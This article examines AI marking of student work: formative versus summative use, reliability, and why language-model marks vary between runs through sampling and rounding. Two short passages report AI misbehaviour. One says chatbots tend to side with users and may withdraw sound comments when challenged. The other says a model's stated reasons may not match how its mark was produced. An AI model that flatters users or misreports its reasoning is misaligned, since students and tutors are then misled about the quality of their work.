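# AI-generated feedback and grading: formative and summative use, and the problem of marks that vary between runs

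## Two purposes of assessment, and how a language model marks

AI marking is the use of artificial intelligence to comment on students' work, score it, or both. Software has scored short essays for years in large tests such as the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admissions. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made AI marking far easier to take up. A teacher can paste in an essay and a set of criteria and get back a page of comments and a mark. Many institutions allow this for practice work but forbid or limit it where the mark counts, partly because a language model, unlike most older marking software, can give the same essay a different mark the second time.

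### Formative and summative

Educators call assessment for practice "formative" and assessment for the record "summative". The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced both words in 1967 in an essay on judging curricula, not students. *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), the German translation of that essay, separates the goals of evaluation from its roles. The goal is always to find out how good something is, and the method is basically the same for a coffee machine as for a curriculum, but the roles differ. In the formative role, developers try out a half-finished curriculum to learn whether it takes too much teaching time, keep the results to themselves and use them to improve it. Evaluation is summative when school officials ask whether the finished curriculum is enough better than its rivals to justify the cost, and the results go to people outside the project.

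Scriven disagreed with the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who thought the formative role of evaluation was more valuable than the summative one. His counterexample was a set of successful but racist primary-school textbooks from the late 1950s, which schools stopped using only after a negative summative evaluation. In *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, Clinton and Hattie (2024) illustrate the two roles with an example from the evaluator Robert Stake, in which the cook tasting the soup is formative evaluation and the guests tasting it is summative.

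Bennett (2011), in *Formative assessment*, credits the psychologist Benjamin Bloom with extending the distinction between formative and summative evaluation from curricula to students, two years after Scriven's essay. For Bloom, formative evaluation supplied "feedback and correctives at each stage in the teaching-learning process", while summative evaluation judged what a learner had achieved by the end of a course. This can make the difference look like one of timing, with formative tests in the middle and summative tests at the end.

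Sadler (1989) argued in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* that the distinction between formative and summative assessment "relates to purpose and effect, not to timing". Summative assessment sums up what a student has achieved, mostly for certification, and normally has no immediate impact on learning, though it may have a large effect on the student's life. Formative assessment uses judgements about a piece of work to help the student get better at producing such work. For Sadler, information about the gap between a student's work and the standard is feedback only if somebody uses it to change the gap; otherwise it is "dangling data". One of his examples is a grade given alone, since a student who sees only a letter has nothing to act on. He also thought grades could be counterproductive for learning.

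Black and Wiliam (1998), in *Assessment and Classroom Learning*, a review that did much to popularise formative assessment, defined it more broadly. They included every activity by teachers or students that yields information for adjusting teaching and learning. They acknowledged that the term had no tight, widely accepted meaning, and it still has none. Brookhart and DePascale (2025), in *Assessment to Inform Teaching and Learning*, describe definitions that range from any process that reveals how students think to only those processes that actually improve performance. They write that formative and summative assessment are usually distinguished by primary purpose, with formative assessment informing teaching and learning and summative assessment certifying or reporting learning. Their chapter adopts Black and Wiliam's 2009 definition, which is based on how evidence is used. Under this definition,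 classroom practice is formative to the extent that teachers, learners or their peers use evidence of achievement to decide on the next steps in instruction, and are likely to decide better than they would have without it.

Clinton and Hattie would drop the phrases "formative test" and "summative test" because anyone can interpret any test either way. They are right that the difference lies in the interpretation, but they go a little far. As Bennett points out, a good process cannot make up for an unsuitable instrument, and a test that yields one total score gives a student little to work with.

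The same mark on the same essay can be used in two ways. A history student, for example, hands in a 1,500-word draft on the causes of the 1848 revolutions. The tutor notes that the second paragraph blames failed harvests without citing any evidence, and gives the essay 58. The student may add the evidence or ignore the comment, and nobody records the mark. If the student then submits the same essay unchanged at the end of term, and the tutor applies the same criteria and again gives it 58, the mark goes into the student's record and counts towards a degree.

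For rules about AI, the practical distinction between formative and summative assessment is whether the result counts, which a university can check. Assessment is formative when it is meant to help a student improve and has no effect on a recorded result, and summative when it counts towards one, such as a course grade or a qualification. This is cruder than the scholarly definitions. Bennett, for instance, gives each type a primary and a secondary purpose, so a final essay can also carry useful comments.

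### Marks, reliability and validity

The 58 is a *mark*, the number given to one piece of work. A *grade* is the category a mark falls into, such as pass, B or First (the top class of a British degree). A *grade boundary* is the lowest mark that earns a given grade. If the boundary is 60, marks of 58 and 59 earn the same grade, but a mark of 60 earns a higher one.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain the standard way of making this exact. Imagine repeating the whole procedure of measurement many times on the same student. The average of all the results is the "true score", and the distance between any one result and that average is measurement error:

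$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the observed mark, $T$ the true score and $E$ the error. If five attempts at marking an essay give 61, 58, 63, 59 and 59, the average is 60, which serves as an estimate of the true score, and the second attempt was 2 marks too low. Across a group of students, the reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in marks (variance being the usual measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation) that comes from real differences between students:

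$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 marks. In a class whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 100/109, or about 0.92. In a class of more similar students, with a standard deviation of 5, the same error gives a reliability of 25/34, or about 0.74. Reliability can therefore be high even when the error is large enough to worry a student near a grade boundary, so it helps to ask for the error in marks as well.

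The first feature of this definition that matters for AI is that somebody has to decide what counts as a repetition. It might be a second request to the same model, a second marker, or a different essay question on another day. Lee and Harris stress that no choice is universally correct. The investigator picks the sources of error that matter for the intended use. A study that only sends the same essay to the same model again can't show whether another model, or a professor, would agree.

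The true score is only the long-run average of the marks a procedure produces, so it can differ from the mark the essay deserves. A marker who adds exactly 10 marks to every essay is perfectly repeatable, and the reliability coefficient does not change. Lee and Harris note that this kind of bias can lower validity without affecting reliability.

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use given to a mark. *Validity Evidence for Assessments* (Lane, 2023) quotes the American professional standards for testing, which require evidence and theory to "support the interpretations of test scores entailed by proposed uses of tests". Validity therefore depends on how the mark is used. Evidence that justifies using a mark of 58 to tell a student "this needs another draft" may fall well short of what a university needs before it withholds a degree class.

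Textbooks usually say that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, because marks can be consistently wrong. For formative work, Sadler preferred the logically equivalent statement that validity is sufficient for reliability but not necessary. He wanted a teacher diagnosing a weak essay to worry first about whether the diagnosis is right and only then about whether the grade is repeatable. Formative comments still need to be rigorous, since a wrong correction halfway through sends the work in the wrong direction. Clinton and Hattie report that Scriven considered it a fallacy that formative evaluation could be less rigorous than summative evaluation.

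### One marking request from start to finish

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values that its developers set by training it on enormous amounts of text. Its basic operation is to take some text and compute how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. The model produces sentences and pages by repeating this operation.

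Suppose the history tutor has such a model mark the essay. The tutor's software first combines the instructions (mark out of 100, write three comments, put the mark on the last line), the marking criteria and the essay into one long text. Essay criteria usually describe levels of performance, each with a range of marks, so the model has to find the description that fits best and then choose a mark within its range. The tutor may add a few essays that people have already marked, as examples.

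The software sends this text to the model, which converts it into tokens and computes probabilities for the first token of the reply. A selection step picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. This process produces both the comments and the mark. A mark of "62" appears because it was a likely continuation of the text before it, not because a separate part of the system added up points. If the instructions ask for the mark first, the comments cannot influence it, although many current models write out some working before they answer. The software then finds the mark in the reply and stores it. One complete request of this kind is a *run*.

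The comments may not give the actual reasons for the mark, even though they read as if they do. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that the English exam regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, cites research in which the reasoning steps that AI systems report do not necessarily match the process behind the answer. A tutor also should not read a probability of 0.7 for the token "62" as a 70% chance that 62 is the right mark, because it only measures how likely that token is to come next.

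Most candidates for English school qualifications still write their exams by hand, so software must turn the scans into text before a language model can mark them. Williamson notes that a language model doing the transcription can replace what a student wrote with a more common word, or "correct" a mistake that the marker was supposed to see.

### Five kinds of automated marking

Prompting a general model is the newest of five methods that Williamson distinguishes. The methods differ in where human judgement enters and in whether the system is *deterministic*, meaning the same answer always produces the same output.

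| Method | How the mark comes about | Where human judgement enters | Same answer, same mark every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The program applies a scoring rule | In the rule | Yes |
| Engine with hand-picked text features | A formula, fitted to marked answers, combines features such as length or vocabulary | In the choice of features and in the marked answers | Yes |
| Neural network trained from scratch | The network finds its own features in marked answers | In the marked answers | Yes |
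| Fine-tuned language model | Developers train an existing language model further on marked answers | In the marked answers | Not necessarily, but more so than with prompting alone |
| Prompted general model | The model receives a mark scheme or instructions, with no training on marked answers for the task | In the mark scheme and the prompt | Not necessarily |

The simplest case is a science question whose answer is "oxygen". The program gives one mark to everyone who wrote the word and none to everyone else. An examiner has made all the judgements beforehand, deciding which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts. No such rule can mark an essay, so the second method starts from essays that people have marked. Developers choose measurable features, perhaps more than a thousand of them, and fit a formula that predicts the human marks. If the formula is simple, an expert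 can see exactly how each feature affects the result. The neural network lacks that transparency because nobody can readily say what its internal features mean. But once trained, it still gives the same answer the same mark every time.

Whether the fourth method involves random selection depends on how the developers build it. Some fine-tuned models only sort an answer into one of the available score points, which requires no random selection. Others write out the mark as text, as a chatbot does.

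Prompted models do not guarantee consistent marks. Chance can affect the selection of each token, and the way providers run and update their models also causes variation. Williamson remarks that this may be obvious to AI specialists but surprising to everyone else, since people have learned from earlier technology to expect machines to be consistent even when they are wrong. Consistency was the main advantage of the older essay engines. In a 2013 comparison that Williamson quotes, human markers had the advantage in understanding what a task was meant to assess, and the engines had "complete consistency".

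A deterministic engine always gives an unchanged answer the same mark, but that mark can still be wrong. The engine can give a good but unusual essay the same low mark on every run, or give two equally good answers different marks because one uses a synonym. Williamson's comparison of the trained and prompted systems lists the reliability of their marks as an open empirical question for all of them, including the deterministic ones.

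Prompted models are attractive because they skip the most expensive step, collecting marked answers. The trained methods need these answers, usually to the same question that is being marked. English exam boards rarely try out or reuse their questions, so the answers seldom exist when marking begins. A tutor with thirty essays on 1848 is in the same position. A general model needs only the criteria and the essay. Unlike with the older engines, though, the mark may vary between runs, so anyone who relies on it has to ask what another run would have given.

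## Why AI feedback is often limited to practice work

Universities that let a language model comment on drafts but not set marks that count, such as the University of Sydney, rely on the argument that mistakes matter less on drafts because they don't affect recorded results. If the feedback on the history student's 1848 draft includes undeserved praise for the unsupported second paragraph on failed harvests, the student still has weeks to discover the mistake. A student who doubts a comment can question it or run the draft again. Nobody ranks students by their drafts, so it matters little if a classmate gets better advice. Immediate comments may also help more than a tutor's better comments three weeks later.

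Most of this stops being true once the essay counts towards a grade. The student may need a formal process to challenge the mark, and two equally good essays with different marks can lead to different degrees. The argument for limiting AI feedback to practice work therefore holds even if the feedback is mediocre, as long as its mistakes do little harm. How much harm they do depends on how students use the feedback, and the evidence on that is less reassuring than the argument.

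### Noticing a bad comment

Students can correct a bad comment only if they notice that it is bad. In the 2025 paper *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, 167 of the 2,389 comments (7%) that a model wrote on a mock statistics exam contained errors, even though the model had the correct answers. At that rate, a student who receives twenty comments will get one or two wrong ones on average.

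*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2025), by Tiffany Li of the Stevens Institute of Technology and her collaborators, reports how well learners catch such errors. The researchers had 177 college students and adult learners study introductory statistics with a chatbot programmed to make specific factual errors. The learners had a textbook, a search engine and a small cash incentive to report problems. According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), from Stevens News, they still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. The researchers chose errors relevant to the topics being learned, so the gap shows how much mistakes can harm learning, not how often real chatbots make them. The harm was greater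 for learners who knew little about the subject. Some participants checked an answer only when it clashed with what they already believed, which does not protect a beginner.

In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), students also struggled to tell correct feedback on programming work from incorrect feedback unless the code and the comment were both simple.

Marking errors can mislead strong students too. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied an automatic marker from an introductory computing course. Students described in plain English what a piece of code did, saw whether the software marked them right or wrong, and later answered slightly changed versions of the same problems. Marking wrong answers as right harmed learning, largely because students missed the error. The screen always showed model answers and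 a labelled diagram, but many students skimmed or skipped these after being marked right. Higher-performing students missed these errors more often than lower-performing ones, possibly because they were more confident in their wrong answers. Marking right answers as wrong lowered later performance among students who took part by survey, but not among those who had to explain their thinking to an interviewer.

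Knowing some statistics helps a student check a claim about statistics, but it helps much less against undeserved praise, because a confident student has no reason to check the work again. A history student who is wrongly told by the model that a paragraph lacks evidence loses a few minutes checking, but one who is wrongly told that it is well supported will probably leave the fault in the final essay.

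*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from 252 learners, who were randomly assigned to receive maths feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to receive none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who got none, apparently because they noticed the errors and spent longer on the feedback. But the paper reports no such advantage for the half-wrong feedback, and learners answered identical questions before and after. Learners also have far less reason to doubt a tool that is wrong in 7% of its comments than one that is always wrong.

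### Asking again

In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher writes that students will challenge the tool long before they challenge the teacher. This supports the idea that students can question AI feedback, but the teacher's examples are all points the tool wrongly took off, often because a screenshot cut off part of the page. Students have an obvious motive to dispute those errors but none to dispute errors in their favour.

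Few students ask for help when nothing prompts them to. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026) followed 13,037 students at the University of Queensland who wrote practice questions, worked examples and other study materials for their classmates. The researchers changed the software each semester. In one semester, students could request a single set of AI comments but couldn't reply to them. In the next, they got no comments but could open a chat panel to ask for help at any time. In the last, the software showed comments, asked students to pick which suggestions to pursue, and opened a conversation about those.

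Students who had the optional chat panel opened it for about 1% of their drafts and went on to edit the draft in 32 of 15,548 cases. Students who received fixed comments edited immediately afterwards in 18.8% of cases, and those the software guided through the process edited in 28.9%. The last two figures are not quite comparable, because Alsaiari and colleagues counted only immediate edits for the fixed comments but any later edit for the guided version, which also used a newer model.

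The optional panel tested whether students start a conversation, not whether they question a comment they have already received. The guided version comes closer to testing the second, and students using it selected suggestions for 63% of their drafts. Many students will therefore engage with a comment if the software makes it the next step, but very few will seek a second opinion.

The benefit looks smaller in classmates' ratings of the finished materials. On a five-point scale, the estimated averages were 4.19 with fixed comments, 4.24 with the optional panel and 4.33 with the guided version. Students with the optional panel, who almost never used the AI, did slightly better than students who received its fixed comments. Alsaiari and colleagues compared successive groups without random assignment, so differences this small could easily come from differences between the students in each group.

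Asking the same chatbot again is also a weak way to check its feedback. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a chatbot may retract a sound comment if a student disputes it.

### Speed, quality and what students learn

The case for fast feedback depends on what the student would otherwise get. Many students would get no feedback on a draft, and AI comments do reasonably well compared with none. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 459 upper secondary students wrote argumentative essays in English as a foreign language. Feedback from a language model improved their revisions by 0.19 standard deviations compared with no feedback. Researchers write such effects as *d* or *g*, and usually consider 0.2 small.

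Comparisons of AI and human feedback have given different results as models have improved. Steiss and colleagues (2024) compared human and ChatGPT comments on 200 school essays and found the ChatGPT comments worse overall. *Man vs Machine* (Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov, 2024) cites this result and two others that agree with it. But quality ratings do not show whether students learn less from the worse comments, so Chevalier and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 110 economics undergraduates in London. The students received comments from an instructor, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4, and neither they nor the person who marked their work knew which. The AI comments replaced the instructor's comments before release, so AI had no advantage in speed.

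Among students who opened their comments, those who received them from ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on the next assignment than those who received them from an instructor. That is a large effect for education, but the evidence is weak because the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the difference across all students was not significant. Students who received comments from ChatGPT 4 scored 0.08 standard deviations lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of about 0.3.

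The meta-analysis *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) pools 41 studies with 4,813 students. It finds an advantage of 0.25 for AI feedback on learning performance, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60, and concludes that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. The interval is also compatible with a slight advantage for human feedback or a considerable one for AI, and results varied widely among studies of language and writing. The average result gives little reason to wait three weeks for a tutor's comments when a model's are available the same day.

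There is much weaker evidence that AI feedback improves what students can later do without help. A student can improve a draft by following instructions without learning anything. In the largest recent trial to measure both outcomes, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), AI comments improved drafts but produced no detectable gain in learning. The trial involved 354 students in an introductory economics course at an American university. For each essay, a teaching assistant either wrote comments unaided or received suggestions from a model to accept, edit or ignore. Students then revised their essays and took a short test on the material.

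Revisions after AI-assisted comments were better by 0.50 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The two groups did not differ significantly on the test. The assistants wrote more comments with the model's help, about 15 per essay instead of 7.5 on the second assignment, so students had more to act on. GPT-4o also scored the drafts using the same rubric-based procedure that had produced the suggestions, which could have biased the scores. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of its judgements, and Lu and colleagues argue that bias is unlikely because students wrote the essays themselves. Still, the benefit appeared in the scores GPT-4o gave but not on the test, which people marked without knowing which group each student was in.

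In this trial, the teaching assistants took about as long with the AI suggestions as without them, so it does not show that AI saves time. If a person must approve every comment, students may get better comments but not necessarily sooner.

Other studies show a similar gap between immediate and later performance:

- In a live programming course, *It's Complicated* (2026) found that AI feedback went with a better chance of success on the next submission in several comparisons. It found no clear link with whether students eventually solved the problem.
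- *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) found that merely offering AI feedback did not significantly raise scores on a later test. The title is more confident than the data. Students inclined to use the feedback seemed to benefit more from the offer, but that difference was not significant either.
- *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies published up to the end of 2024, found an overall benefit of 0.36 for automated feedback of all kinds, old and new. The effect of ChatGPT feedback was not significant, and little of the learning carried over to new writing tasks.

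The last of these also found that gains in structure, content and coherence were still present at a later test, although gains in grammar and spelling had disappeared. The meta-analysis found no significant differences between types of tool, so the non-significant result for ChatGPT does not show that it is worse than older tools.

Fast AI feedback is therefore probably better than no feedback, and recent evidence does not show it to be worse than human feedback on average. But it mostly improves the student's current piece of work, which is a modest benefit when the purpose of practice is to improve the next one.

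### When the comments change between runs

Both comments and marks vary between runs. For *Can We Trust AI to Assess Writing?*, Fitriani and Rini (2025) submitted 23 Indonesian students' descriptive texts to the free version of ChatGPT three times, each in a new session. The marks were stable, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.93, which means that about 93% of the variation in marks came from differences between texts. At least five texts got the same mark all three times, while the marks for others varied by up to 3 points. Marks across all the texts ranged from 5 to 19.

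The comments covered the same five areas in each run (content, organisation, vocabulary, language use and mechanics), but the advice within them changed. Fitriani and Rini print all three sets of comments for one text about a beach. The first set suggested describing the water and the wind, the second the sound of the waves and the smell of the breeze, and the third all the senses. On organisation, the first two sets recommended linking words such as "next" and "also", whereas the third recommended a catchy opening and a conclusion. All three included advice to check subject-verb agreement.

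The three sets of advice do not conflict, so a student could follow all of them, and someone who ran the text three times would have more ideas to choose from. Two tutors would probably differ in the same way. The variation would be harmful if the history student got advice to cut the paragraph on harvests in one run and to expand it in another. The student would not know which comment to follow, or would see only one and be unaware of the conflict.

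Runs can also differ in what they leave out. If the beach text lacked a conclusion, two of the three sets of comments left that out, and a student who ran the text only once would probably not have found out. Such omissions are hard to spot because each set of comments looks complete.

The study cannot show how common contradictions are, because Fitriani and Rini sorted comments by topic and counted how often each topic came up. "Add detail" and "cut detail" would both count as comments on content. They also criticise ChatGPT for not mentioning whether students had dealt with its earlier suggestions. That criticism is unfair, since the researchers had submitted unchanged texts in separate sessions, so there were no revisions to notice and no earlier suggestions to refer to. But students who start a new conversation for every draft will have the same problem unless they paste in the previous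 comments.

Stable marks do not guarantee sound comments, either. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) asked several GPT and Llama models to score more than 5,000 essays and explain each score. The explanations generally matched the scores, with more praise for high-scoring essays and more criticism for low-scoring ones. But the scores agreed only weakly with those of human markers. The models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than humans did, and longer essays with minor language errors lower. A student with an underdeveloped essay may therefore get a generous mark and comments that seem to confirm it.

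### Marks on practice work

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, tested whether students could use ChatGPT marks as a formative benchmark to see where they stand on a draft. They took 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, each already marked by one academic against seven criteria, and chose them to cover a wide range of marks. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, then marked the essays under four conditions. In the simplest, the model was given only the criteria and one essay in a new chat. In another, it marked the essays one after the other in the same chat. In the other two, it was also given human marks as a guide, either alone or with the markers' feedback.

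The human mean was 66.1, and the models' means ranged from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher. The differences on individual essays were larger, from 24 marks too low to 21 too high. The models marked weak essays up and strong essays down, a pattern called *mark compression* that other models also show. According to the statistical model that Kay and colleagues fitted, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a human gave 50, and about 67 to an essay that a human gave 80.

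Some flattening of the marks is expected, because each essay had only one human marker and a second person would also tend to mark the extreme essays closer to the middle. But that effect alone would hardly lead to similar marks for essays that the first marker gave 50 and 80. Giving the AI human marks and feedback helped only a little, and not consistently.

Running the essay again would not have revealed the problem. Kay and colleagues had each version mark 15 of the essays five times, using the simplest condition. The overall marks for an essay typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 with GPT-4o and 2 with GPT-5.1, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.97 and 0.82. Marks on single criteria varied more, with an ICC as low as 0.50 for one criterion. A student who ran a weak essay five times could get similar marks in the mid-sixties each time and wrongly conclude that the essay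 was safe.

The harm done by a misleading practice mark depends on whether students act on it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Chevalier and colleagues cite earlier research in which grades alone improved students' later performance. In their own trial, among students who had submitted the assignment, those with a grade one standard deviation higher were about 23 percentage points more likely to open their comments. Low marks may discourage the students who most need advice from reading it, or more diligent students may simply earn higher grades and read more comments. In the economics trial, by contrast, Lu and colleagues found that the provisional score teaching assistants gave a first draft had no significant effect on the quality of the revision, once they allowed for the quality of the draft.

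Kay and colleagues conclude that students would be unwise to rely on language models to benchmark their work. They recommend that students compare their work with the marking criteria themselves or exchange feedback with classmates. Newer models than the two they tested may compress marks less, but comments are easier to check than marks whichever model produces them. A student told that the second paragraph cites no evidence can reread that paragraph, but has no comparable way to check a mark of 66. Since Mathew and colleagues found that comments and scores lean the same way, comments that point to something specific in the text are probably safer for practice than general verdicts such as "a strong and well-argued essay".

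### How practice reaches the record

Comments on practice work often affect final grades, even though the practice mark itself does not. In one of the two courses that Chevalier and colleagues studied, students submitted a research proposal for no credit, received comments on it, and then wrote the project it described, which was worth 20% of the course grade. In the other course, three linked assignments each counted for 20%, and comments on one informed the next. If feedback from ChatGPT 3.5 did lower students' later marks, the lower marks went on their records even though a person had marked every assignment. A person had also read all the AI comments before students saw them and had found none inappropriate or harmful.

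Comparisons between students therefore matter for practice work too. At the time of that trial, ChatGPT 3.5 was free and ChatGPT 4 required a subscription. If students had chosen their own tools, those who could pay might have received better advice on the proposal and submitted better projects. Chevalier and colleagues also found that AI comments worked less well for non-white students than for white students, by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations among those who opened them. This was one of four subgroup comparisons in a small trial, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If the result were confirmed, limiting AI to drafts would not remove the disadvantage.

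Helpful comments cause the same difficulty. In the economics course, AI-assisted comments improved the revised essays students handed in for grading, so students without them would have been at a disadvantage. Lu and colleagues swapped the groups for the second assignment, so each group had the comments once. In an ordinary course, some students will use a model on every draft and others never will. Giving everyone the same tool and instructions would narrow that gap, although the Queensland figures suggest that access alone will not get many students to use it.

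## Why the same work can get different marks

Suppose the history tutor sends the 1848 essay to a model on Monday and gets 58, then sends it again on Tuesday and gets 64. With the grade boundary at 60, the student's grade depends on the day. If the tutor used the same model, settings and text both times, the difference is run-to-run variation, which comes from chance and from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. But the tutor may have reworded a criterion, or the provider may have updated the model. The two marks would then come from different marking procedures, and the marks could differ even if each procedure were repeatable.

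### Chance in the choice of words

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for every token that could come next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $T$ is the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice.

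Suppose the reply has reached its last line, only "58" and "64" are plausible, and the score for "58" is higher by 0.5. At temperature 1, "58" is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely as "64", so the software picks "58" about 62% of the time and "64" about 38%. At temperature 0.2, dividing by $T$ widens the gap from 0.5 to 2.5, and the software picks "58" about 92% of the time and "64" about 8%. Two runs would then disagree about 14% of the time, compared with 47% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

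Lowering the temperature makes 58 more common whether or not 58 is the right mark. If the essay deserves 64, lowering it from 1 to 0.2 cuts the chance of the right mark from 38% to 8%.

Marks often vary less because of the random draw for the mark itself than because of the draws that produce the comments before it. A reply with three comments runs to a few hundred tokens, and the software draws every one of them. For example, after "The second paragraph", the next word could be "explains" or "asserts". "Asserts" makes a complaint about missing evidence likely, which in turn makes a low mark likely, while "explains" makes praise and a higher mark more likely. By the last line of each reply, the mark may be almost certain, with a probability of 0.99 for 58 in one run and 0.99 for 64 in the other. A high probability for the mark in a single run is therefore weak evidence of what the next run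 will give.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 chat requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again while the server was handling several at once, and compared the replies token by token. The first few hundred tokens usually matched, but after the first difference, most replies had almost no matching stretch before the next one. Rounding caused the first difference here, but a random draw would have the same effect on everything after it. The comparison looked only for identical tokens, so it doesn't measure how often differently worded replies would still end in the same mark.

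In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuned models to mark the same university exam answers five times, sampling the models' outputs randomly. Depending on the model, 50% to 64% of the criteria received different marks across the five runs.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning can also vary. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that users cannot turn reasoning off or set an exact budget for it in these two models, because the model adjusts the amount itself. Two runs on the same essay can therefore differ in how much the model reasons before it gives a mark.

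### Which models still have a temperature setting

Several leading commercial models no longer allow the obvious remedy, which is to turn the temperature down. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but the two strongest models in the guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model accepts either a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists temperature among the outdated settings that developers should remove.

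Some of Google's models accept a temperature setting but ignore it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores a custom temperature but returns an error message for custom values of certain other settings. A tutor who set the temperature to 0 would get no warning, and the university's records could show "temperature 0" beside a mark produced at the default temperature.

Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests controlling determinism through the amount of reasoning and a schema, a fixed format for the answer. A schema can guarantee that the mark is a whole number between 0 and 100, but the same work could still get 58 in one run and 64 in the next.

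Users may also hope to get repeatable results by fixing the seed, the starting value from which software generates its "random" numbers. The same seed produces the same series of numbers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that with a fixed seed the model makes a "best effort" to repeat a response, but identical output isn't guaranteed. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), researchers sent OpenAI's models thousands of requests with fixed seeds and still found occasional differences, concentrated at a small number of positions in the text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the arithmetic that produces the probabilities can still vary when the seed is fixed.

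### Why temperature 0 is not enough

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such sums on graphics processors (GPUs), which work on many parts of a calculation at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a common explanation for changing outputs, that these parts finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

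The order of addition changes because of other people's requests. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The software picks the fastest way to split up the sums for a batch of that size, and a different split changes the order in which numbers are added. If the tutor's request shares the server with three others on Monday and thirty on Tuesday, the scores can differ slightly. No text from the other requests gets into the tutor's reply. The server would produce exactly the same output if every user repeated every request, but the tutor controls only one of those requests.

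Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 replies gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

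The numerical differences behind this are tiny. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, on a set of competition maths problems with a common low-precision number format, the standard deviation of the most likely token's probability averaged about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. A difference of that size might raise the chance of a mark of 58 from 62% to 62.5%, which is trivial compared with the effect of the random draw.

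Small shifts in scores matter most when two tokens are about equally likely. With only two candidates and a temperature of 1, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability, $p$, by $p(1-p)$ times that amount. The factor is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the same pattern on several models and types of GPU, with significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any near 0 or 1.

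At temperature 0, rounding changes the output only if it reverses the order of the two highest-scoring tokens. A gap of 0.5 between the scores for "58" and "64" would usually be too large for rounding to reverse. But if the model first writes a few hundred tokens of comments, the top two tokens will be nearly tied at many points, and one early reversal can lead to a different mark.

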